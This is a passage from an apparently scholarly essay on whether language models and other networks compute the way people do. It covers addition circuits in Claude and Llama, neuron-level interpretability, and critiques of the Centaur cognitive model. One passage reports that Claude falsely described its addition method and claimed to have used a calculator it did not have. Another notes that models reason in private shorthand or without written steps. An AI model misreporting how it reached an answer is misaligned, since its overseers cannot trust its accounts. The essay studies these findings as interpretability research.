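Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. Activity throughout the network rose and fell periodically with the input numbers. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores, and replacing the network's scores with the formula's lowered the loss on unseen pairs. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance.

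They could also follow the algorithm's growth during training. The circular method developed gradually while the network still relied mostly on memorised answers. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, removed the memorised part. The network answered the training pairs equally well early and late in training, even though it had switched from using mostly memory to using a rule.

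*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that the network represents numbers as rotations and composes the rotations. Few people would add like this, so by Zednik's criterion the network's algorithm differs from ours. Yet finding this algorithm gives us a much better reason to credit the network with knowing modular addition than the memorised pairs did.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

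Arithmetic is only one of the things a language model learns, and nobody can describe the whole model with a few formulas. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study on its research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, adds two-digit numbers. According to the study, the model uses parallel paths to add 36 and 59.

When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, so the sum must end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and the model answers 95.

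The last-digit path relies on units that act like entries in an addition table, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The model needs such an intermediate step because of how its units work. A unit adds up the influences of its inputs and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose a unit in a single step tried to detect every pair that makes 5, with influence $f(x)$ from the first number and $g(y)$ from the second. Then

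$$[f(1)+g(4)] + [f(2)+g(3)] = [f(1)+g(3)] + [f(2)+g(4)]$$

If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive too. The unit is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

Anthropic's researchers tested the account by changing the model's internal activity. When they reversed the activity that represented "ends in 6", the model answered 98, keeping the tens digit and changing only the last one. When they interfered with the estimates of size, the last-digit path worked as before. One result did not fit the account perfectly. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to 9, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have led to 92. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers warn against reading too much into such patterns.

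The model also uses the same table entries in text that isn't an arithmetic problem. For example, the entry for "6 plus 9" became active at the end of a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced that entry with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" could not explain this change, so the model has learned a component of addition that it can apply wherever a text requires it.

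When asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found no trace of this school method in the computation. Claude had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had learned to add in whatever way made its predictions more accurate. In a summary of a July 2026 paper, passed on by the feed service RSS Parrot, Anthropic similarly wrote that Claude can report on a small set of its representations, while much more processing goes on automatically.

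Claude's written working can also be accurate. In the same 2025 study, its steps for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal computation. But when a problem required the cosine of 23,423, Claude wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none and apparently guessed. A model's account of its own algorithm is therefore a hypothesis that researchers have to test like any other.

### How people add

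On paper, most people add 36 and 59 the way Claude said it did. In their heads, they use various methods, such as adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. Nearly all of these methods rely on memorized sums of single digits, and Claude also has a table of these sums.

People also seem to treat exact and approximate sums differently. In *Sources of Mathematical Thinking* (1999), Stanislas Dehaene, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues taught bilingual people new sums in one of their languages and tested them in both. The participants were slower to give exact answers in the language they hadn't been taught in, but chose approximate answers equally quickly in both. Dehaene and Laurent Cohen had earlier described a patient with brain damage who would accept 5 as the answer to 2 + 2 but reject 9.

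The resemblance to Claude's two paths may be superficial. People can estimate or calculate, whereas Claude combines an estimate with a last digit every time and never carries. The two methods should also fail on different problems. Someone who forgets to carry will say that 36 + 59 is 85, but can't make that mistake with 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. Claude could be wrong by ten on either problem if its estimate of the sum was poor enough. Comparing errors on many such problems would test the similarity better than comparing diagrams.

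Unlike Claude, people have some idea of how they add, though they often misjudge their own thinking. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave plausible but false reasons for their choices. So Claude's false report of how it adds isn't clear evidence that it is like or unlike us.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the open model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in a circle, so the obvious guess was that Llama moves six steps around that circle, much as the small network rotates its own.

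When asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving internal activity from one question to another. When they put the activity for "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they put the activity for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. The model did represent the months as a circle where it read the word "August", but not where it did the addition. If the researchers had stopped after finding the circle, they would have wrongly concluded that the model used it to do the addition.

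The addition itself does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where many of the researchers work, goes through 6 + 8. The answer is at 0 on the circle of period 2 and at 4 on the circles of periods 5 and 10. These positions fit 14, but they also fit 4 and 24, and larger circles distinguish between the three. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one part of one layer, take part in these sums for numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

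This explains some of the model's mistakes. For offsets of up to a year, the model answered 82% of the month questions correctly, and most errors came when the answer ran past December. On many questions it got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", it had computed the correct sum (30) but failed to convert it into a month. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that Llama was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of the time over all sums up to 96.

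The account has gaps. The researchers had to make the signal ten times as strong as normal to steer the model's answers through the circles, and Goodfire calls the account compelling but incomplete.

| Who adds | How they represent numbers | How they get the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A person on paper | Decimal digits | Adds each column from memory and carries |
| The small network of Nanda and colleagues | Positions on five circles unrelated to ten | Combines turns and picks the best-scoring answer |
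| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Last digit and approximate size | Combines a memorised last digit with an estimate |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Positions on circles that fit base 10 | Adds on every circle in parallel |

The table offers some support for the nurture argument. The small network learned circles unrelated to ten, and its training data contained no human notation. Llama was trained on human text and learned periods that suit decimal numbers. It also numbers the months from January, as people do on forms. But neither language model learned the step-by-step method of addition that its training text describes in thousands of places. Human data evidently influenced how the language models represent numbers more than how they add them.

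### Rules, symbols and bundles of heuristics

In other tasks, language models seem to use something closer to symbols. Yang and colleagues also examined how Llama3-70B completes the ABA and ABB patterns. Some attention components in the early layers replace each token with a marker for its role, such as "same as the first item". Components in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and later ones look up the token that currently has that role. When they copied activity from a prompt with one pattern to a prompt with the other, the model's prediction changed as this account implies.

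This is close to the kind of rule with variables that Marcus's team said infants could learn and simple networks could not. The model computes its answer using roles that don't depend on the particular tokens.

Arithmetic looks messier. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models solve sums with a "bag of heuristics". One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, another when the second number is even, and each makes some answers more likely. No single heuristic is enough, but together they make the right answer the most likely. Anthropic's researchers found much the same in Claude, where almost nothing represented the complete answer until the last layers.

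Such a model arguably still has an algorithm, since estimating the sum's size and finding its last digit is a procedure that works for all two-digit numbers, even if many small parts carry it out. But column addition works for numbers of any length because the same step repeats, whereas each heuristic covers only the range in which it developed. A model that relies on heuristics should therefore become less accurate as numbers grow, unless it writes out the columns and carries as it goes. The written steps are then part of its algorithm, and the system as a whole may add very much like a schoolchild.

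### Reading single neurons

Researchers also have to decide which parts of a network to study. For years most of them thought that single neurons were the wrong choice. One famous neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. Researchers therefore trained a second network to separate the concepts and studied that one instead. Anthropic's account of how Claude does addition relies on such a tool, so part of what it describes could be an artifact of the tool.

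Several groups questioned this view in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour took no more neurons than artificial features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers, including Cammarata himself, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came from an old image network in which almost no neurons in the last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% of them did after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He offers all this as a working hypothesis.

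*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to his essay, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. It reports that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Triggers that look unrelated can lead to the same contribution. One neuron in Llama, for example, adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

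Model size is the main complication. In Goodfire's test model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders can't tell whether the methods work on the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are secret.

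Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to explain how a model works, just as a complete and correctly annotated list of parts is not enough to explain how an engine runs. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models, towards work that could help with safety sooner. Of the outcomes Zednik lists, failure therefore still best describes research on the leading models as wholes, and researchers have so far succeeded only on individual tasks.

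### When several algorithms fit

Even after a successful study, more than one algorithm may remain possible. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn modular addition by a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues found. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called the two methods the clock and the pizza in 2023. Both place the numbers on circles, but the pizza method finds the point halfway between the two inputs instead of adding their angles.

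The clock and pizza methods can give identical answers, and a researcher who looked only for circles would find them in both. They differ when the two inputs lie opposite each other on a circle, because the point halfway between them is then the centre, which indicates no direction. A pizza network has to rely on its other circles for such pairs, so its confidence should depend on how far apart the inputs are, while a clock network's should not. Choosing between two proposed algorithms requires a test like this, for which they predict different results.

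Researchers can also miss an algorithm because their tools don't suit it. Earlier researchers analysed modular multiplication with tools designed for ordinary addition, found it hard to interpret, and suspected that the network used a less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) used mathematics suited to multiplication and found that the network had turned multiplication into addition, then used circles to do the addition. For example, when numbers wrap round at 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so 2 is $3^2$ and 4 is $3^4$. Multiplying 2 by 4 then means adding the exponents to get $3^6$, which is 1, the same result as wrapping 8 round at 7.

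Maxime Méloux and colleagues generalised the problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) by searching tiny networks for every explanation that met the usual standards. They often found many. Different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and different algorithms passed the same intervention tests. Larger networks are unlikely to have fewer such explanations. To claim that a model's algorithm resembles ours, researchers therefore need to show that the proposed algorithm passes the tests and that it explains the model better than rivals that would also pass.

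### Whether shared data lead to shared algorithms

Vision is a good test of the nurture argument, since image networks learn from photographs that people took and labelled. The evidence was encouraging when Zednik wrote. He cites a 2017 study by Samuel Ritter and colleagues, which found that these networks, like children learning words, group objects by shape more than by colour. However, the strength of this preference varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

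A year later, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether people and networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They made pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a standard network 22%. The network had learned from over a million photographs to recognise objects well, but it relied mostly on texture.

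The difference came largely from the training. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer identified the object, it chose shape 81% of the time. A very large network from Google reached 87% in 2023. More varied training made networks more like people, but ordinary photographs had not been enough. A child walks round objects, picks them up and sees them in changing light, and labelled snapshots provide only part of that experience.

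A network can also learn to use road signs, Zednik's own example of situatedness, for the same purpose as people but recognise them by different features. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues stuck a few black and white strips on a stop sign, and a network classified it as a speed limit sign, although human drivers would have stopped.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, argues more broadly that models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if one model learned from text and another from pictures, because both kinds of data reflect the same world. To measure this, they took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many items the two lists shared. For unrelated models,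 the lists would overlap by about 1%. The overlap with the vision model was higher for better language models, reaching about 16% for the best.

That is far above chance but still far from full agreement, and Huh and colleagues do not settle what it means. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that larger networks get higher scores on many similarity measures merely because of their size. After they corrected for this, most signs of overall convergence disappeared, though models still tended to agree on which items were close neighbours. Even complete convergence would show only that models share representations, not that they use them in the same way. Llama, for example, represents the months in a circle but does not use that circle to add. Agreement between models, most of which are similar in design and trained on overlapping data, also does not show that they agree with people.

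To compare a network with a brain directly, researchers record how neurons respond to a set of pictures, show the same pictures to the network, and fit a simple formula that predicts the recordings from the network's activity. Then they test the formula on new pictures. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects better also better predicted the responses of neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. If that trend had continued, engineers would have moved closer to the brain's methods just by improving object recognition.

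But in 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that as networks became still more accurate, they became steadily worse at predicting such neurons, because they relied on different parts of the image. Training them to attend to the features that people use reversed the decline. The results for language are less uniform. The same year, Richard Antonello and colleagues found that larger language models kept getting better at predicting brain scans of people listening to stories. But a formula of this kind shows only that the network contains information that also affects the brain, and two quite different procedures can use the same information.

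Reading times are another way to compare language models with people. A word's surprisal measures how improbable the model rated it. It is the word's contribution to the training loss, measured in bits, so a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10. People read surprising words more slowly, so if a model's predictions resemble theirs, its surprisals should predict where they slow down. Among small models, those that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023) found that among larger models, those that predicted text better predicted reading times worse. Large models are trained on so much text that they can often predict a rare name at which human readers still hesitate. In a further study, surprisals matched reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, whereas Olmo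 3's pretraining was up to 3,000 times as long.

Zednik compared the kind of data that people and machines receive, but the amount matters too. A model trained on the kind of text people read, but thousands of times as much of it, develops expectations that no person could have. The nurture argument works best for models trained on a roughly human amount of human data, and hardly anyone builds those, for commercial reasons.

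### Learning from checked answers

The argument also depends on machines learning from what people produce, which has become less true since 2018. Developers now train reasoning models partly on problems with automatically checked answers, where a method that no person would think of earns the same reward as a familiar one.

This weakens nurture more than situatedness, as chess shows. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned only by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. According to a 2021 study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, which Nanda and colleagues cite, it acquired many human chess concepts early in training and later reinvented human opening theory. People and AlphaZero play by the same rules, and some ideas are useful to anyone who plays by them. The same is probably true in mathematics, where a proof has to respect the same definitions whoever writes it. But a shared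 problem makes only the useful concepts likely to recur, not the whole method of choosing a move.

Language models start from human text, and later training may mostly strengthen what is already there. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* found that training Llama further on questions about months sharpened its base-10 circles and did not make it switch to a circle of twelve. But the training was brief and the model was small, and longer training may change more. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a model trained with checked rewards alone mixed several languages in its reasoning, and that rewarding it for keeping to one made it slightly less accurate. GPT-6 Astra's private shorthand in the ARC games also suggests that training may do more than strengthen what is already there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing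 out its reasoning.

This evidence means that we can't reliably judge what happens inside the newest models by how closely their written reasoning resembles ours. It doesn't show that they think in alien ways, because a model can write less down and still use the same algorithm. A more direct test would be to trace one skill, such as addition, through a model's whole training and see whether checked rewards replace the algorithm learned from human text or only make it more reliable. Olmo 3 would suit this test because its developers documented every stage.

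## Judging a learned model as an explanation of human thinking

A cognitive model is meant to explain how people carry out a mental task, not only to perform it. Psychologists used to write such models by hand, with a few adjustable numbers for things like learning speed or fear of losses. Some now train large networks on human data and offer those as cognitive models. Such a network can be useful to psychology even if nobody has traced its algorithm, but the evidence required depends on what its makers claim.

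### Predicting, showing what can be learned, and explaining

Many children learning English go through a stage of saying "goed" and "breaked". In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a small network to turn verbs into their past tenses. It made similar mistakes, although nobody had given it a rule for adding "-ed".

Someone could claim that the network predicts which verbs children will get wrong. A researcher can support this claim by comparing the network's mistakes with those of new children on new verbs, without considering how the network works.

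A researcher could claim that a network shows that the past tense can be learned without a built-in rule. To support this claim, the researcher needs to know exactly what the designers built in and what data the network received, and the data should be roughly what a child hears. The network can still work quite differently from a child. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) calls this a how-possibly explanation, because it shows one way an ability could arise. If the network learns the past tense, that proves it can be learned under those conditions, but a failure proves little because a different network might succeed.

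The most ambitious claim is that children form past tenses the same way the network does. Supporting it requires evidence against other procedures that would produce the same mistakes. Researchers can get this evidence by changing one feature of a task at a time, and by checking whether the model shares people's limits and unusual errors. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince examined the past-tense network this way in 1988 and pointed out that it gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail", which no child would say.

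### How well Centaur predicts people

The most ambitious recent attempt is Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) compiled Psych-101, a collection of data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. They rewrote each participant's session as text containing the instructions, what the person saw and chose, and what happened next.

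They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, on these texts. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total. Only the words that recorded a human choice counted towards the loss, so the model learned to predict people's responses rather than the experimenters' instructions.

The researchers scored each model with the kind of loss used to train language models, averaged over people's choices. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random between two options gives 0.69. A score of 0.44 means the model typically gave the person's choice a probability of $e^{-0.44}$, or 64%, and a score of 0.56 corresponds to 57%.

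| Test | Centaur | Llama | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

For the first row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with 14 hand-written models that together covered most of the experiments, and Centaur outperformed them in all but one. The other rows show results for experiments that were not in its training data. In the second, people searched for treasure on flying carpets instead of in spaceships. The third, which used three slot machines, is partly interpolation, since Psych-101 included games with two slot machines and games with more than three.

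The comparison was somewhat unfair to the hand-written models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately, but here each model had to use one set of numbers for everyone. Centaur, by contrast, could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier choices in its prompt. In the game with three machines, the hand-written model also had to use numbers fitted to a different game. Its score of 0.98, not much better than the 1.10 for guessing, is therefore weak evidence of how well it could do.

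Some of Centaur's other results are harder to attribute to an unequal comparison. People take longer to respond when they are torn between options, and statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in response times, compared with 77% for the hand-written models, even though Centaur had not been trained on response times. Its internal activity also predicted brain scans slightly better than Llama's did, though this result has the weaknesses common to all comparisons of this type.

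### Behaviour no person could show

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur could do things people cannot. Cathleen O'Grady's report for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), describes a memory test in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. The group could also get it to respond in one millisecond in a reaction-time test.

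The digit test is stronger evidence against Centaur than the reaction-time test. Centaur's prompt contains the whole session as text, so the model can copy a list from it without remembering anything. People's limited short-term memory affects nearly everything else they do, from mental arithmetic to choosing between slot machines, and a model without that limit has to get the same results in some other way. The reaction-time test is weaker because Centaur produces text and was never meant to control when a button is pressed. Its answer of one millisecond shows that it will comply with an absurd request.

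In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers's group argues that Binz and colleagues had not subjected Centaur to severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if it worked differently from people. The group also doubts that psychologists would learn anything about the mind even if Centaur passed such tests, because successfully predicting behavior does not explain it.

### Whether Centaur reads the task

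Other critics suspected that Centaur barely used the descriptions of the experiments. People repeat themselves, alternate and fall into habits, so a model can often guess someone's next choice from the previous ones without knowing what the choice is about. Xie and Zhu tested this in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* by giving Centaur the record of choices without the description of the task. It still beat the hand-written models in some experiments.

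In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed their text in three ways. In one task, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn from the results which trees grow well in which garden.

1. They removed the instructions but kept the record of each round, such as a tree's leafiness, the button pressed and the points won.
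2. They removed everything except the buttons pressed.
3. They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the hand-written models on all four tasks when it was given no instructions or was told to answer "J". When it was given only the buttons people had pressed, it did so on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

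The result with only the buttons is good evidence that Centaur can exploit habits. The other two results are weaker. A reader who sees that someone refused a tree, got no points and would have won 50 by accepting it can work out most of the game without instructions. Centaur was trained to predict what people did in a transcript, and the people in this one had plainly not pressed J every time, so ignoring the order to answer "J" was the right way to predict them. It does show, though, that Centaur does not behave like a participant following instructions. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of what had been removed.

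Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments. They used eight smaller models trained on the same data, not Centaur itself. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives when part of the text is missing:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score with altered text}}{\ln k - \text{score with full text}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of options, and $\ln k$ is the score for guessing. Suppose there are two options and a model scores 0.493 with the full text, which is 0.2 better than guessing. If removing the instructions worsens its score to 0.525, it is still 0.168 better than guessing, so $R$ is 0.84.

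| Text given to the model | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Vague words such as "a shape" or "some points" in place of what people saw and won | −0.12 |
| Only the choices and the list of possible answers | −0.26 |

So the instructions mattered little, as Liu and Ding had found, but what participants saw and won mattered a lot. The negative numbers mean the models did worse than guessing. Part of that drop may have occurred because the altered texts were so strange, since a model that was not trained on text repeating "You see a shape" hundreds of times in a row may give confident nonsense. Still, a model that relied only on habits would have kept most of its accuracy, and these models did not.

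Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier rounds. In one experiment, people picked the odd one out from sets of three objects. The sets were unrelated, so their order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions. In another, each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer, and shuffling changed the predictions considerably. Order evidently affects the models' predictions mainly when it carries information. The claim that the models use only a shortcut therefore seems too strong, at least for the smaller relatives of Centaur, although they do use one in some tasks.

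### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

A model can predict each of a person's choices well and still behave nothing like a person when it plays by itself. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain this with a game in which one of two slot machines pays out more often, and the machines swap payout rates halfway through. Suppose someone chooses the first machine 55 times, notices the change, and then chooses the second 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will correctly predict 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but if it played the game by itself, it would never switch machines.

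Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play three games, feeding its own choices back into its prompt. In the game with the swap, Centaur predicted choices better than Llama but adapted less well when it played, and in some runs it never changed machines. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning program, not people, so this part of the study is less direct evidence about human thinking. Centaur made many more errors than people do in a card-sorting test that was new to it, in which the player has to discover a rule that later changes without warning.

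In the third game, players choose between two slot machines and know whether they have one free choice left or six. People with six choices explore more, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues, who made Centaur, reported that it won about as much as people in this game (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found no such effect of the number of choices left on Centaur's play. One group fitted a measure of exploration, while the other plotted how often Centaur chose the better machine. Until somebody applies both measures to the same runs, Centaur's ability to stand in for human participants remains doubtful even in a game it was trained on.

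Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, asked whether a good fit needs anything like Centaur's training. They used the spaceship game, known as the two-step task. A player picks one of two rockets, each of which flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other 30%. The player then picks an alien, who may give them treasure.

Psychologists designed this game to separate two ways of learning. Suppose a rocket goes to the planet it rarely visits, and the player finds treasure there. A player who repeats whatever worked will take the same rocket again. A player who has a model of the game will take the other rocket, because it goes to that planet more often. Most people do some of each. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur's runs covered the same range.

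Da Pelo and colleagues gave five ordinary language models a description of how the rewards might be arranged, without training them on anyone's choices. The models' fit to human choices came close to Centaur's. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times, while Centaur's can be read off directly. But it supports their main point that several different systems can fit the same choices, so we cannot tell from the fit which of them works as people do. They call the mistake of thinking we can the "ascription fallacy".

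### What Centaur has been good for

Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, conclude that Centaur is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They point out that the same method would work on almost any data with some regularity, whether or not a mind produced them. Centaur's lead author, Marcel Binz, partly agrees. When The New York Times (2025) asked whether Centaur pointed to a new theory of the mind, he said that it "doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hopes it will serve as a standard for measuring theories.

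His group gave one example of how this could work. In an experiment on shopping decisions, people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had approved each one. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate a possible explanation, that people count approvals and consult the best expert only to break a tie. They turned this into a formula, which predicted people's choices better than the three strategies in the original study but worse than Centaur.

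They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had picked a product with fewer approvals but a better expert behind it. Suppose only the best expert approves of the first product, while the second- and third-best approve of the other. Counting gives 1 against 2. A rule that gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 gives 1 against 0.75. If a shopper puts a share $s$ of the weight on the second rule and the rest on counting, the other product is worth

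$$0.75\,s + 2\,(1-s)$$

and the first is worth 1 under both rules. The shopper therefore prefers the first product if $s$ is more than 0.8. When the researchers let people mix the two rules in this way, the formula matched Centaur. On a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the tie-breaking formula had scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the mixed formula 71.7.

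The mixed formula explains these choices, and anyone can read it and test it on new shoppers. Centaur's predictions showed that the first formula had missed something predictable, where a psychologist might have dismissed the remaining errors as noise. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models this way, to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score that any theory could reach given that people are partly unpredictable. They also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can do this as well as their 70-billion-parameter copy of Centaur, as long as the experiment resembles those in the training data. On 18 unfamiliar experiments, only three of their 14 trained models beat the best ordinary language model in the study.

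Centaur's makers have not answered their critics point by point. Live Science asked them about Liu and Ding's findings for *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no response by the time it published. The group's later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), bears on how far Centaur generalises. It introduced Psych-201, a collection with 208,021 participants. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people better than Llama by 0.28 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement.

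The same study found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting people in every model family tested, which is a reason for caution about using chatbots in place of human participants. Within the Qwen family, the decline grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Training a model to reason correctly removes mistakes that psychologists want to study. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference to its predictions of that individual.

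### Photographs and controlled experiments in vision

Bowers had made a similar case about vision before Centaur existed, in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, which he and a dozen colleagues published in 2022. Many researchers had called networks trained on photographs the best models of how people recognise objects, because such networks classify photographs more accurately than any other model and better predict people's errors and brain activity.

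Bowers's group replied that researchers cannot tell from ordinary photographs which features a network is using. Things shaped like elephants nearly always have elephant skin. If a brain cell responds to the shape and a network responds to the skin, the network will predict the cell's activity on nearly every photograph. Researchers have to separate the two features, as Geirhos's team did with the cat in elephant skin, to find the difference.

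Gaurav Malhotra, one of the group, ran a more demanding experiment of this kind. He and his colleagues taught people and networks to sort unfamiliar objects that differed in shape and also in some small detail, such as the colour of one part. People relied on shape and often overlooked the detail, even when it was the better guide. Networks relied on the detail, and more so as it became more informative. Even a network that had first learned to prefer shape did this. So a network can match people's preference for shape on one test without having it for the same reason.

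In another example, people look at two short vertical lines, one above the other and slightly to one side, and say which way the lower line is shifted. A square around the pair makes this harder. Adding more squares in a row on either side makes it easier again, apparently because people see the row as one group and the lines as another. In standard networks, the extra squares only interfere more. Bowers's group listed many findings like this one and concluded that the networks explained almost none of them.

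The journal published the article with many commentaries. Tal Golan and colleagues answered that neural networks are a language for expressing many different hypotheses. If networks trained to label photographs fail an experiment, that refutes those networks, and researchers can then try a different design or different training. The result with the squares supports this reply, because Adrien Doerig and colleagues reproduced the effect with a capsule network, a design that groups parts into wholes. James DiCarlo, Daniel Yamins and others argued that a model of vision must at least give an answer for any image, which most psychological theories cannot do. They invited critics to turn classic experiments into tests to run on every model.

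In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues accept that networks will have an important part in future models of vision, but continue to disagree about how to measure success. The disagreement matters when someone combines the results into one score. A model that gets credit for its predictions on thousands of photographs and loses a little for failing ten experiments may rank first, even though each experiment showed that it was using the wrong feature. A theory of vision that got those ten experiments right but could not process a photograph would get no score at all. It seems best to report the two kinds of result separately, since each exposes a weakness that the other can hide.

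### Language models as theories of language

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2023), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi challenged Noam Chomsky's argument that knowledge of grammar is inborn. Language models produce fluent, grammatical text without being given a grammar. Piantadosi argued that they are also real theories of language, more precise than those of Chomsky's followers because they make a definite prediction about every sentence. He considered different network designs to be rival theories and argued that linguists should prefer those that predict language best.

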